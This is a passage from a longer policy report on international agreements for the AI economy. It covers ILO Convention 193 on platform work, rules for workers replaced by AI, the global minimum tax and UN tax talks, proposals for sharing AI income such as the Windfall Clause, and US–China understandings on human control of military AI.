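A digital labour platform is a company such as Uber that finds work for people through an app and uses software to hand out jobs, set pay or close accounts. The World Bank estimates that between 154 million and 435 million people do such work (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN labour organisation sets first international employment standards for gig workers*). Most platforms treat these workers as self-employed, which usually frees the company from paying a minimum wage, sick leave or social insurance.

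The ILO negotiated a convention on platform work at its annual conferences of 2025 and 2026. Each country sends four delegates: two from its government, one from its employers and one from its unions. Each delegate votes individually, and a convention needs two thirds of the votes to pass.

In 2025 the delegates had to decide whether the standard would be binding. Human Rights Watch's *ILO commits to global standards on Gig work* (2025) reported that a majority of governments and the union delegates wanted a binding standard, while employers and some governments, including those of the United States, India and Switzerland, did not. People's Democracy's *Multi Polarity Underpins the ILC Meeting*, an article in the newspaper of an Indian communist party, adds Britain, Japan and China to the opponents. The supporters won, but the conference settled only about 15% of the text that year. That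 figure comes from Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*, an article-by-article assessment of the convention by Sangam Tripathy, who advises a federation of Indian app-based drivers and couriers.

On 12 June 2026 the conference adopted the ILO's binding *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), Convention No. 193. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026) reports how several governments voted.

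| Government | On a binding convention, 2025 | On the final text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against |
| China | Against, according to People's Democracy | For |
| Japan | Against, according to People's Democracy | For |
| India | Against | Abstained |
| Britain | Against, according to People's Democracy | Abstained |

The American delegate, Lorenzo Riboni, told the conference that the United States did not support binding, prescriptive rules for fast-changing parts of the economy, and that rigid rules would hurt the workers they were meant to help. If People's Democracy is right about 2025, China changed sides within a year. By then the text had become softer, and a vote in favour does not oblige a government to ratify.

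Employers got some of what they wanted. Le Poidevin reports that the head of the International Organisation of Employers welcomed the freedom the text leaves countries to define employment in their own way. Delegates heavily contested the articles on automated systems, partly because the articles arguably moved the ILO from labour standards into technology standards, according to MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, an analysis from the employers' law firm Littler.

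Amanda Brown, who spoke for the unions, called the result a landmark. But in the Labour Review article, Tripathy counts the rules on pay, social security and review of automated decisions as losses for workers. The conference also ran out of time for a recommendation, a non-binding guide to putting the convention into practice, and may not return to it for two or three years.

### Who counts as a platform worker

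The convention covers anyone who does paid work that a platform organises or facilitates, whether online or in person, and whether or not the law treats them as an employee. A platform meets the definition only if it uses automated decision-making systems. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) concludes that a website that only lets people post job advertisements is not covered. De Stefano is a law professor who assisted the union side in the negotiations, so his readings tend to favour workers.

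Governments can exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if including them would cause substantial problems. They must first consult employers and unions and then give the ILO their reasons.

The convention requires governments to make sure that platform workers are classified correctly, guided mainly by the facts of the work. News reports described it as ending the practice of classifying these workers as contractors, but the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* confirms that it imposes no particular status. Status still matters for pay, because platform workers who count as employees must receive at least the minimum wage, if the country has one, while governments only have to consider whether to provide the same for the self-employed.

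### Rules on management by algorithm

Before workers start, platforms must tell them whether automated systems monitor or evaluate their work or make decisions about it, and how far this affects their working conditions and access to jobs. Platforms must give unions and other workers' organisations the same information. They do not have to disclose the formula the systems use, and another article requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information.

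Workers also gain the right to ask for a written explanation of any significant automated decision that harms their working arrangements and access to work. They can ask for a review, "as appropriate", if an automated decision withholds money they are owed, suspends or closes their account, or ends their engagement.

Under these two rights, a worker can be entitled to a review of a small loss but only to an explanation of a larger one. Suppose a courier earns $5 a delivery and usually gets 20 a day. If the software withholds her pay for one delivery, she can ask for a review. If it cuts her to eight deliveries a day for turning down too many jobs, she loses $60 a day but has a clear right only to an explanation. De Stefano argues that a "suspension" can include hidden downgrading of this kind. His argument concerns a separate article, which bans suspensions on discriminatory or otherwise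 unlawful grounds, and a court might not accept it for either article.

The convention also leaves unclear whether a person must carry out the review, since it requires only that platforms have "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano takes this to mean that someone must be able to examine the facts, listen to the worker and reverse the decision, because a second program using the same data and logic would repeat the first one's answer. Tripathy points out that an earlier draft called for human review, and that negotiators replaced this with the vaguer phrase. De Stefano's reading makes better sense of the word "review", but he concedes that spokespeople for employers and unions wrote this article of the convention in private, which leaves courts with little record of what they intended.

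Even a strict reading would not require the reviewer to spend a minimum amount of time on a case, so the benefits official with 200 drafts a day counts as "involved" in every ruling. To find out whether platforms' reviewers check cases more carefully, governments could require platforms to publish how many decisions each reviewer handles and reverses. A reversal rate close to zero would not prove that reviewers were approving decisions without properly checking them, because the software might be accurate, but an inspector could then examine a random sample of cases.

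The same software also manages many people outside platform work. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of the managers surveyed worked in firms with at least one tool that automates part of management, such as setting schedules or monitoring staff. The average in the European countries surveyed was 79%. The convention gives no rights to a warehouse employee whose shifts depend on such a tool, although it might give them to a courier who collects parcels at the same warehouse. European Union law covers some of these employees, but its general data protection rules focus on decisions made solely by machine, so an employer may be able to avoid them by having a manager approve the software's recommendations.

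### Supervision without penalties

The convention will enter into force a year after two countries ratify it, so it could not bind any country before June 2027. A country that ratifies it cannot give notice of withdrawal until the convention has been in force for ten years, and if it misses the one-year window that follows, it must wait another ten. Ten years is a long time in AI, but the text refers to systems "based on algorithms or on similar methods" and names no particular technology, so it should age fairly well.

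The ILO's constitution requires every member, including those that voted against the convention, to put it before the legislature or other competent authority within 18 months at most. That authority is free to reject it. The United States has ratified only 14 of more than 190 ILO conventions, and MacDonald and colleagues do not expect it to ratify this one. They consider ratification likely in dozens of other countries, including EU members, which already have a directive on platform work.

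Countries that ratify a convention must send the ILO regular reports on their law and practice. Unions and employers can add comments, and the ILO often learns from these that a law is not being enforced. A committee of independent jurists studies the reports and publishes its criticisms, and delegates at the annual conference question some of the governments in public. Unions, employers and other ratifying states can also bring formal complaints, and a serious one may lead to a commission of inquiry.

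If a government ignores the commission, the conference can recommend further action. It first did so in 2000, when it asked members to review their dealings with Myanmar over forced labour there. The ILO cannot fine a state or a company. A worker may be able to sue a platform, but only in a national court, once the country has written the convention into its law.

This kind of supervision changes the calculation in the two-country example, where a rival answered cheating by racing too. ILO members do not strip their own workers of protection to punish another state. A country caught breaking a convention therefore keeps its 4, instead of dropping to 2, and suffers only embarrassment, a loss of e. On average, cheating is worth 4 − pe, where p is again the chance of being caught, and keeping the convention is worth 3. Cheating is therefore the better choice unless pe is at least 1. If the ILO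 catches half of all breaches, e must be at least 2 to deter cheating, which is the same loss a renewed race would cause.

That may not matter much for most labour standards, because governments tend to ratify conventions they already mostly follow. It would matter for a rule that made a country lose a large economic lead.

### When software replaces the worker

Convention No. 193, which governs how software manages people, does very little for people whom software replaces. Suppose a ride-hailing company buys self-driving cars and closes its drivers' accounts. The drivers have no clear right to a review, because managers, not an automated system, made the decision. The ban on unlawful closures probably doesn't help them either, since in most countries a company may lawfully replace contractors to save money. Once the last driver has gone, the company is no longer a digital labour platform,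 because the definition requires "work performed by persons".

The convention could even slightly encourage companies to replace workers. If a delivery costs $6 with a courier and $6.20 with a robot, the company uses the courier. If new protections raise the cost of the courier by 5%, to $6.30, it uses the robot. This suggests that rules on managing workers and rules on replacing them belong together. It isn't a good reason to leave couriers unprotected, as robots are likely to become cheaper anyway.

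The ILO's Termination of Employment Convention of 1982 comes closer, as it covers dismissals for technological reasons, among others. Employers must give reasonable notice, or pay instead, and consult workers' representatives on how to avoid dismissals or soften their effects. Dismissed workers are entitled to severance pay, unemployment benefits or both. About 35 countries have ratified it, including France and Spain, but the United States, China, Japan, Germany, Britain and India have not. Brazil ratified it in 1995 and withdrew the next year.

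A replacement clause for AI could build on that text and add retraining. The figures below are only illustrations.

| Part | Possible rule | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 days before AI or robots take over the work of 20 or more people | The employer cuts the jobs first and reports it later |
| Consultation | Talks with workers' representatives while the plan can still change | The employer signs a contract for the system before the talks begin |
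| Severance | One month's pay for each year of service | The employer turns staff into contractors first, so that they don't qualify |
| Retraining | Six months of paid training for a job that exists | The employer pays for a course that no other employer recognises |

A state would break the agreement if its law left out one of the four parts, or if the state knew that employers were ignoring the law and did nothing. An employer's breach would not automatically count as a breach by the state. ILO experts can find gaps in a law by reading it. To judge what happens in practice, they would need figures on how many jobs employers had replaced and how many of the workers who had held them had been paid.

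Those figures would be hard to get, because employers can usually give another reason for a dismissal. In March 2025 New York State added a box to its mass-layoff form for employers to tick if automation was a cause, and in the first months no employer ticked it. A clause could avoid the question of motive by using a measurable trigger. It could apply, for example, when a firm cuts the staff in one occupation by 10% within a year while its output holds steady, unless the firm can show that AI and robots were not the reason. A firm that moved the work abroad could show this fairly easily, so the clause would also have to cover foreign suppliers that use AI.

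Even that trigger would miss employers that stop hiring. If an insurer with 1,000 claims handlers loses 9% of them each year and replaces none, it has about 754 after three years. Almost a quarter of the jobs are gone, but nobody has been dismissed and the staff has never shrunk by 10% in a single year. The missing white-collar jobs in the United States seem to have been lost largely in this way. Severance cannot help graduates who were never hired, but a levy on firms whose staff shrinks while their output grows could pay for training and first jobs. It would also hit firms that became more efficient without AI.

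A clause of this kind would delay replacement rather than prevent it. If an employee costs $60,000 a year and an AI system can do the same work for $15,000, the employer saves $45,000 a year by switching. An employee with nine years of service would receive nine months' pay, or $45,000, which would use up the first year's saving. After that, the employer would save as much as it would without the clause. This makes the clause easier to accept than the 48-hour week, whose cost never ended, and a country that adopted it alone would fall behind by only about a year. The delay would be a more serious problem in industries where an early lead in AI makes it easier to get further ahead.

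Governments would still struggle to enforce such a clause at their borders. One possible method comes from the American match law, which required foreign governments to certify every shipment. An importing country could ask for a certificate that a foreign insurer or call centre had followed the replacement rules. But customs officers who doubted a certificate could test the matches, while the buyer of a service would have to trust the foreign government's inspectors. Countries that depend on exporting services might also see the demand as protectionism.

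Negotiators might do better to start with something closer to the match ban. For example, a treaty could require that a person with the power to say no decide every dismissal, in all firms and not just on platforms. If a proper review takes two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, it costs $120, which is trivial next to a year's wages. The rule would not save many jobs, because the manager could still approve the dismissal, but it would keep dismissal decisions with people.

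## The global minimum tax and the sharing of AI income across borders

Severance pay and retraining can support a worker for a year or so, but pensions, schools and hospitals need money every year, and governments raise much of it by taxing wages. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue. When AI replaces paid workers, this revenue falls, and some of the income that replaces their wages may become profit in another country. Governments have one working agreement on taxing the profits that companies report abroad, the global minimum tax of 2021, but American companies have been exempt from most of it since January 2026.

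### What a country loses when wages go

Suppose an insurer pays 100 claims handlers $60,000 a year each, and the state takes 35% of those wages, or $2.1 million, in income tax and social security contributions. The insurer then replaces them all with an AI system that a foreign company supplies for $15,000 a year per job. The insurer's annual profit rises by $4.5 million, and at a corporate tax rate of 25% the state gets back $1.125 million. If none of the handlers finds other work, the state is almost $1 million a year worse off, before it pays any unemployment benefit.

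Now suppose the AI company has few competitors and charges $50,000 per job. The insurer saves only $1 million and pays $250,000 more in tax, so the state loses $1.85 million, nearly nine tenths of what it used to collect. Most of the old wage bill now goes abroad. The tax a country loses therefore depends heavily on competition between AI suppliers.

The AI company also has some choice about where to report its profit. Companies commonly transfer the rights to a product to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which then charges the rest of the group for using them. Transferring the rights to an AI model takes little more than a contract, so it is much faster than moving a car factory, which takes years. If the company earns $5 million from the insurer, spends $1.5 million running the system and pays its subsidiary $3.3 million in licence fees, it reports only $200,000 of profit at home. Tax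 authorities can challenge fees that look too high, but they have few comparable sales to judge by.

Korinek and Lockwood expect the main taxes to stop being useful one after another. If people stop earning wages, governments will have to tax consumption instead of labour. If AI systems later produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources, people's consumption will become a small part of the economy, and only taxes on capital will raise much revenue. A country can tax consumption fairly well on its own because it collects the tax where the customer lives, even when the seller is foreign. Capital income is much easier to move abroad, so governments may end up relying on the tax that most requires them to cooperate.

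### How the minimum tax works

More than 135 countries agreed on a two-part tax deal in 2021 (Bajpai, 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). The first part would let the countries where customers live tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals, but it has stalled. The second part, known as Pillar Two, sets a minimum tax rate of 15% in each country where a large corporate group operates. It applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years.

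Each state that takes part in Pillar Two writes the same model rules into its own law instead of joining a treaty. When a group pays less than 15% tax in a country, the rules determine who may collect the difference. The low-tax country has the first claim, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't use that claim, the parent company's country may collect. If that country doesn't either, the other countries where the group has staff and assets share the money.

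Take a German group that makes a profit of 100 on an island with a 5% tax rate. It pays 5 there, which is 10 short of the minimum. The island can introduce a top-up tax and keep the 10. If it leaves the money uncollected, Germany takes it, and if Germany had no such rule, countries such as France or Japan could take it instead. The group pays 15 in every case, so the island cannot attract it by charging 5. It can only decide whether the other 10 goes to the island or to someone else. This probably explains why tax havens have come round to the idea. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda all expect large windfalls from the minimum tax, according to the Financial Times report discussed by Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*

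Compliance is also easier to check than under a labour treaty. Each group files a standard return showing its profit and tax in every country, and tax authorities exchange these returns. The figures are based on audited accounts. The first returns were due by the end of June 2026.

The rules allow for real business activity by letting a group deduct a percentage of its payroll and tangible assets in a country, such as buildings and machines, from the profit subject to the top-up. The deduction is 9.4% of payroll and 7.4% of assets for 2026, and both rates fall to 5% by 2033. At the final rates, a group with a payroll of 40 and assets of 200 on the island would deduct 2 + 10 = 12 from its profit of 100. The 10% top-up would then apply to 88, which makes it 8.8. A group that reports 100 of licence fees there, without staff or buildings, gets no deduction and owes the full 10.

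AI companies could gain a great deal from this allowance, because chips are tangible assets. If a company puts a data centre worth 1,000 on the island and has a payroll of 10, it deducts 50.5, and its top-up falls to about 5. The allowance also slightly favours AI labour over people. A firm that cuts its annual payroll by 50 and buys machines worth 150 loses 2.5 of its deduction for payroll but gains 7.5 for assets. Negotiators could avoid this by keeping the payroll part of the allowance and dropping the part for assets.

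More basically, the minimum tax sets a floor under the tax that companies pay but does not send the money to the country that lost the wages. In the insurer's case, the AI company reports $3.3 million on an island that charges 5%, and the island will probably collect the $330,000 top-up. The country with 100 unemployed claims handlers gets nothing unless the island and the parent's country both decline to collect it and the AI company has staff or assets in the claims handlers' country.

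### The American exemption

Donald Trump declared on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, that the deal had no force in the United States. Members of Congress then drafted a retaliatory tax, section 899 of a large budget bill. It would have imposed extra taxes on residents of countries whose taxes discriminated against American companies, according to Simmons & Simmons' *G7 statement on application of Pillar Two to US* (2025). On 28 June 2025 the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large rich democracies, accepted an American proposal to exempt groups with a US parent from the second and third claims. G7 leaders called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to the understanding, according to the tax research body IBFD, and Congress dropped the section.

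Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 150 countries approved the exemption on 5 January 2026. It covers fiscal years that begin in 2026 or later, so American groups still have obligations for 2024 and 2025. Other countries can qualify if their tax systems are strong enough, but the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) noted that the United States was the only country listed as qualifying when the deal was announced.

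The official reason, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), is that American law already taxes these companies' domestic and foreign profits robustly. American law is looser in one important respect, because it pools a company's foreign profits. Suppose an American group earns 100 on the island, taxed at 5%, and another 100 in a country that charges 25%. It has paid 30 on a profit of 200, an average of 15%. The American minimum on foreign profits is roughly 12.6% to 14%, so the group owes nothing more. Pillar Two applies to each country separately and would collect another 10 on the island.

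The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan* called the agreement a "historic victory in preserving U.S. sovereignty". *UN tax convention* (2026), by the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, criticizes European Union countries for accepting it without public debate. The Tax Justice Network estimates that tax avoidance by American multinationals costs those countries €14 billion a year.

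American groups are still subject to other countries' domestic top-up taxes, as the accounting firm EY (2026) points out, so an American AI company that reports profit on an island with such a tax pays 15% there. But the island now has a reason to abolish the tax. If it did, Germany would collect the difference from a German group, but no other country may collect it from an American one, so the island could again attract American profits by charging 5%. A state can also collect the full 15% and return part of it. If it taxes a company 15 on a profit of 100 and gives it a grant of 6 towards a data centre, the company has in effect paid 9. Speck wonders whether Pillar Two will lead to a new round of competition through such incentives.

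How the United States won the exemption matters at least as much for a future agreement on AI income as the exemption's terms. The third claim was a clever way to deal with a country that refuses to join, because it let other states collect tax from that country's companies without its consent. The import ban in the match convention worked similarly. But the United States could threaten to do more damage than the claim was worth. If a government expects €1 billion a year from the third claim and €3 billion of harm from retaliation, it can expect to gain from insisting on the claim only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below one in three.

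Most of the leading AI companies outside China are American, so an agreement on AI profits would face this difficulty from the start. It would miss most of the profit unless the United States joined, which would require terms that Congress could accept. Taxes on what an American company does inside a country may be more acceptable to Washington than taxes on its profits elsewhere, since the Treasury's statement recognises the "tax sovereignty of other countries over business activity within their own borders". But the United States has also fought the digital services taxes that some countries charge on technology companies' local sales.

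### The UN tax convention

Many developing countries want the United Nations, where they have a majority, to write tax rules instead of the OECD. The African Group, a bloc of 54 states, proposed the resolution that started the process in 2022. Only eight countries voted against the terms of reference for a convention: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Israel.

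The United States left the talks on 3 February 2025. Its delegate, Jonathan Shrier, called the convention's goals "unwelcome overreach", as RegFollower, a regulatory news service, reported. The delegation also objected that the other countries were moving away from deciding by consensus. The United States intends to reject the outcome and invited others to do the same, according to the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Statement at the Session for the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2025).

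The remaining delegations carried on, going through a first full draft line by line in New York in August 2026. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) judged this a procedural gain for African states rather than a breakthrough. A sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November and is due to end on 10 December. Bajpai reports that three more sessions will follow in 2027, before the text goes to the General Assembly that September.

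The part most relevant to AI is a protocol on services sold across borders, including automated digital services. It would let a country tax a company's income from customers there even if the company has no office in that country. Only one state could tax a given sale, based on a ranked list of connections to each country. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026), from a Canadian think tank on sustainable development, finds broad support for the principle of avoiding overlapping claims but no agreement yet on the ranking.

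The harder dispute is whether to tax revenue or profit. Suppose an AI company earns 100 from customers in Kenya and spends 90 on chips, electricity and research to serve them. A 5% tax on revenue takes 5, which is half of the profit, while a 25% tax on profit takes 2.5. If the company's costs rise to 110, the revenue tax still brings in 5, but the profit tax brings in nothing. Fast-growing AI companies can make losses for years while they may already be replacing Kenyan workers, so a revenue tax is safer for Kenya. But the company may raise its prices in response, and Kenyan customers would then pay much of the tax.

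Many OECD countries consider taxes on revenue unacceptable. As an alternative, the draft would let a state tax "a reasonable allocation of profits", but IISD reports that Switzerland and France found this unworkable and that Kenya thought it open to abuse. AI makes such an allocation especially difficult. If a model costs $1 billion to train and has customers in 150 countries, no obvious rule determines how much of that cost to count against profits in Kenya, and the company would gain by assigning more of it to countries with high tax rates.

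If the delegates cannot agree, they can adopt a text by majority, but it would not bind a state that stays out. The United States has tax treaties with about 60 countries, and these generally let the other country tax an American company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there. A UN protocol could not change those treaties without American consent. Countries without such a treaty would be freer to tax American companies, although they too might face retaliation.

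### Who would control the money

Other proposals aim directly at income from AI. The main ones are taxes on robots or AI use, public wealth funds, and the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would pledge part of any extreme profits. Trammell and Ho, of the research institute Epoch AI, sort such schemes by how much control people get over the capital that produces their income.

Philanthropy gives people the least control, because they depend on the goodwill of the owners. Under a universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash, and citizens influence the companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares, so it can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever the companies move. Universal basic capital gives the shares to citizens themselves. Citizens would have the most control if each owned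 some of the equipment itself and had a switch to shut it down, which would restore something like the power to strike.

Trammell and Ho do not think people necessarily need this much control. Every developed country already makes large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour employers hardly want, and could continue to do so indefinitely. But a basic income depends on the state's power to tax companies, so it is weaker than ownership when they can move abroad. Each scheme needs a source of revenue that cannot easily move abroad.

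| Proposal | Place in Epoch's order | Does money cross a border? | Who decides | What keeps the source of money from moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Basic income, if the state pays out the revenue | No | National parliament | Little, since production can move |
| Tax on AI use | Basic income, if the state pays out the revenue | Only if states agree to share it | National parliament | The customer's location |
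| Public wealth fund | Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends do, if the fund owns foreign shares | The state that owns the fund | Ownership, which survives a move |
| Windfall Clause | Philanthropy, with a binding contract | Yes, by design | The companies that sign and those who distribute the money | A contract that covers the whole corporate group |

A compute permit auction, the method in Plan A, could also raise money, in that case for a citizens' dividend.

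### Taxes on robots and on AI use

A robot tax can be a charge on each machine or a smaller tax break for buying one. South Korea did the second in 2017 by reducing a tax deduction for investment in automation. A charge on each machine requires a definition of a robot, and companies will design around any definition. If the law counts machines, for example, a manufacturer can sell one machine with four arms instead of four machines with one arm each.

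A robot tax can also push production abroad. If a robot costs $20,000 a year to run and the tax adds $5,000, a factory that sells worldwide has a reason to move to a country without the tax. Customs officers could not easily charge an equivalent tax on imports, for the same reason that they could not enforce the 48-hour week. The tax would be easier to maintain for restaurants, hospitals and building sites, which have to stay near their customers.

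A tax on AI use works better, because the state can charge the customer wherever the data centre is. Businesses in many countries already report and pay value added tax on services they buy from abroad, and an AI tax could use the same system. Inspectors can find a foreign supplier's invoices in a company's books, but a company that downloads a free AI model and runs it on its own computers has no such invoices, so a high tax would push users towards these models.

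The rate would probably have to be high. In the insurer's case, the state loses $21,000 of tax on each job, and a 20% tax on a $15,000 AI service brings in only $3,000. To recover the full $21,000 from this tax alone, the state would need a rate of 140%. Even then the service would cost $36,000, well below the $60,000 salary, so the tax would do little to slow the replacement of workers. Most of the gain would still go to the insurer as extra profit, which the state can tax as usual.

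### Public wealth funds

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in a 13-page policy paper in April 2026. The fund would give every American a stake in growth from AI, and AI companies would pay for part of it (Small, 2026, *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss*). It would buy long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy, and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Decoder, an AI news site, notes that OpenAI left the financing for policymakers and AI companies to work out. OpenAI's paper also suggests that the state could raise taxes on the capital gains of the richest, tax companies' lasting profits from AI, and consider a tax on work that machines have taken over.

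OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents these ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". In August the company awarded grants to 14 independent projects to test and develop such proposals. OpenAI would be subject to the taxes it describes, so its support for them has some weight, but it has not named a rate or an amount it would pay.

As OpenAI describes it, the fund would help only Americans. Other countries could set up their own funds and buy shares in American AI companies. Norway's oil fund shows that this is practical, since it invests only abroad and owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies. Norway receives dividends from those companies regardless of where they report their profits. However, a fund cannot buy shares in a company that stays private, and it loses value if AI shares fall.

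The main obstacle is the size of the fund a country would need. Paying 50 million people $5,000 a year costs $250 billion, which would require a fund of $6.25 trillion at a 4% return. That is more than three times the annual output of South Korea, which has about 50 million people, and more than forty times that of Kenya, which has slightly more people. The countries that could lose the most from AI labour may be the least able to buy a share of it.

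Waiting would make this worse if AI can do without workers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell starts from the premise that wealth accumulated by the rich widens the income gap only when machines can easily replace workers. On the standard view, machines have mostly not replaced workers, because having more machines to work with made workers more valuable, but advanced enough AI would reverse this. By the same reasoning, countries that own little capital would fall further behind each year, with no wage growth to make up for it.

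### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a proposal designed at the University of Oxford, suggests that an AI company sign a binding contract to give away part of any profit that was very large compared with the world economy. The company would sign long before it knew whether it would become enormously profitable. The main attraction is that the company could not escape its promise by moving to another country. The contract would also cover the whole group's profit before tax, so shifting money to a subsidiary would not reduce the payment.

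In their illustrative version, the company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of any between 1% and 10%, and 50% of any above 10%. If world output is $120 trillion, the payments are as follows.

| Annual profit | Share of world output | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | 0.1% | $0 | 0% |
| $600 billion | 0.5% | $4.8 billion | 0.8% |
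| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $250.8 billion | 10.5% |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.17 trillion | 18.1% |

Payments become large only if one company grows larger than any in history. Suppose AI profits reach $10.8 trillion a year. If a single company earns them all, it pays about $1.93 trillion. If ten companies earn $1.08 trillion each, each pays $9.6 billion. Their total of $96 billion is about a twentieth of what the single company would pay, although the same number of people may have lost their jobs. A formula based on the companies' combined profits would avoid this, but each company's payment would depend on how well its rivals did.

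O'Keefe and colleagues want the money to reach people in many countries. They regard this as an advantage over taxes, which mainly benefit citizens of the country that collects them. They expect companies to sign because the pledge costs little while a windfall remains unlikely, and because signing could win over the public, attract researchers and make foreign governments less likely to seize the company's property.

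A company that does not sign the Windfall Clause owes nothing, and one that has signed may try to renegotiate once the money is due. OpenAI has already undone a similar promise. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns at up to 100 times the money they put in, and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. In its 2025 restructuring it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit shares instead. The cap was part of OpenAI's own structure, not a contract with outsiders. A promise under the Windfall Clause should be harder to undo, because a separate body would receive the money and could sue for it.

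Governments could turn the pledge into a treaty, and the argument for signing early would apply to them too. For example, five countries might agree that whichever of them hosts the winning company will pay $250 billion, split equally among all five. A country with a 20% chance of hosting it would expect to pay $50 billion and receive $50 billion, so on average it would lose nothing, and it would be insured against the worst case. A country with a 70% chance would expect to pay $175 billion and still receive only $50 billion. The United States is much closer to the second position and would probably want something other than money in return.

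## Agreements to keep humans in charge of military and government decisions

Governments have discussed keeping people in charge of decisions mostly in connection with war. The United States and China have agreed at two summits that people should keep control of certain military decisions, and the parties to a UN weapons convention have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014. For civil government, the main agreement is a Council of Europe treaty, which gives people ways to contest decisions made with AI but does not require a person to make those decisions.

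### Nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account of the meeting included the same commitment, so each government can hold the other to it. The statement had no legal force, and neither side offered a way to check compliance.

It also covers only the decision to use the weapons. Software can still read the satellite data, judge whether a flash is a missile, and give the president a list of responses. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

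His scepticism made statistical sense. If a warning system never misses an attack but gives one false alarm every 1,000 days, and the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If an AI reported only its conclusion that an attack had begun, a leader with ten minutes to respond would still formally make the decision but would have little basis for doubting the machine.

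The United States, Britain and France promised more in 2022, saying that people would also control the actions critical to informing a decision to use nuclear weapons. But in November 2025 the United States and Russia opposed a UN General Assembly committee resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command, control and communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

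The narrow promise of 2024 may hold without inspectors. A government that let software launch nuclear weapons could start a war by accident, so c, its own damage in the two-country example, would be enormous. It would do better to keep the promise whatever its rival did. A government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders might see this differently. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that case, a system that could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. By most accounts, people still had to take the last step before a launch.

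### The Trump–Xi understanding

Donald Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, if the American account is right. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television the next day that they had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent used the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "SI", short for "super intelligence".

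Bessent's wording varied on which military decisions require a human. He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover everything from a missile strike to a fuel delivery. He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. These two later versions would allow SI to carry out smaller attacks on its own.

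The account also comes from only one side, as AsiaOne's report quotes no Chinese official. In 2024, by contrast, both governments put the commitment in writing. Bessent announced no inspections or exchange of data, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

Much depends on what counts as "major". If it meant an attack on more than 50 targets, an army could send out 1,000 drones in one night, each on a separate mission against one target, and none would qualify. Counting targets would also miss a single missile that killed a defence minister and started a war.

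The word "involved" is just as vague. It could describe an officer who approves every shot, or a commander who marks out a search area in the morning and lets drones choose their own targets until evening. Warships already carry guns that fire at incoming missiles by themselves once a sailor has switched them to automatic, because nobody could approve each burst in time. Requiring a person to approve every shot would ban these guns, but if switching a weapon to automatic counts as being involved, almost anything would be allowed.

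Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries over AI. But waiting for human approval slows an army down, so its generals will want to know that the other army is also waiting for approval.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). These weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and already bans several kinds of weapons, including blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so a single party can block them. Even if each party independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 128 would agree is only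 28%.

A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, and on 4 September 2026 it adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirm that the laws of war apply to it, and call for human judgement and control over its use. They also cover ways to reduce risk and hold people accountable.

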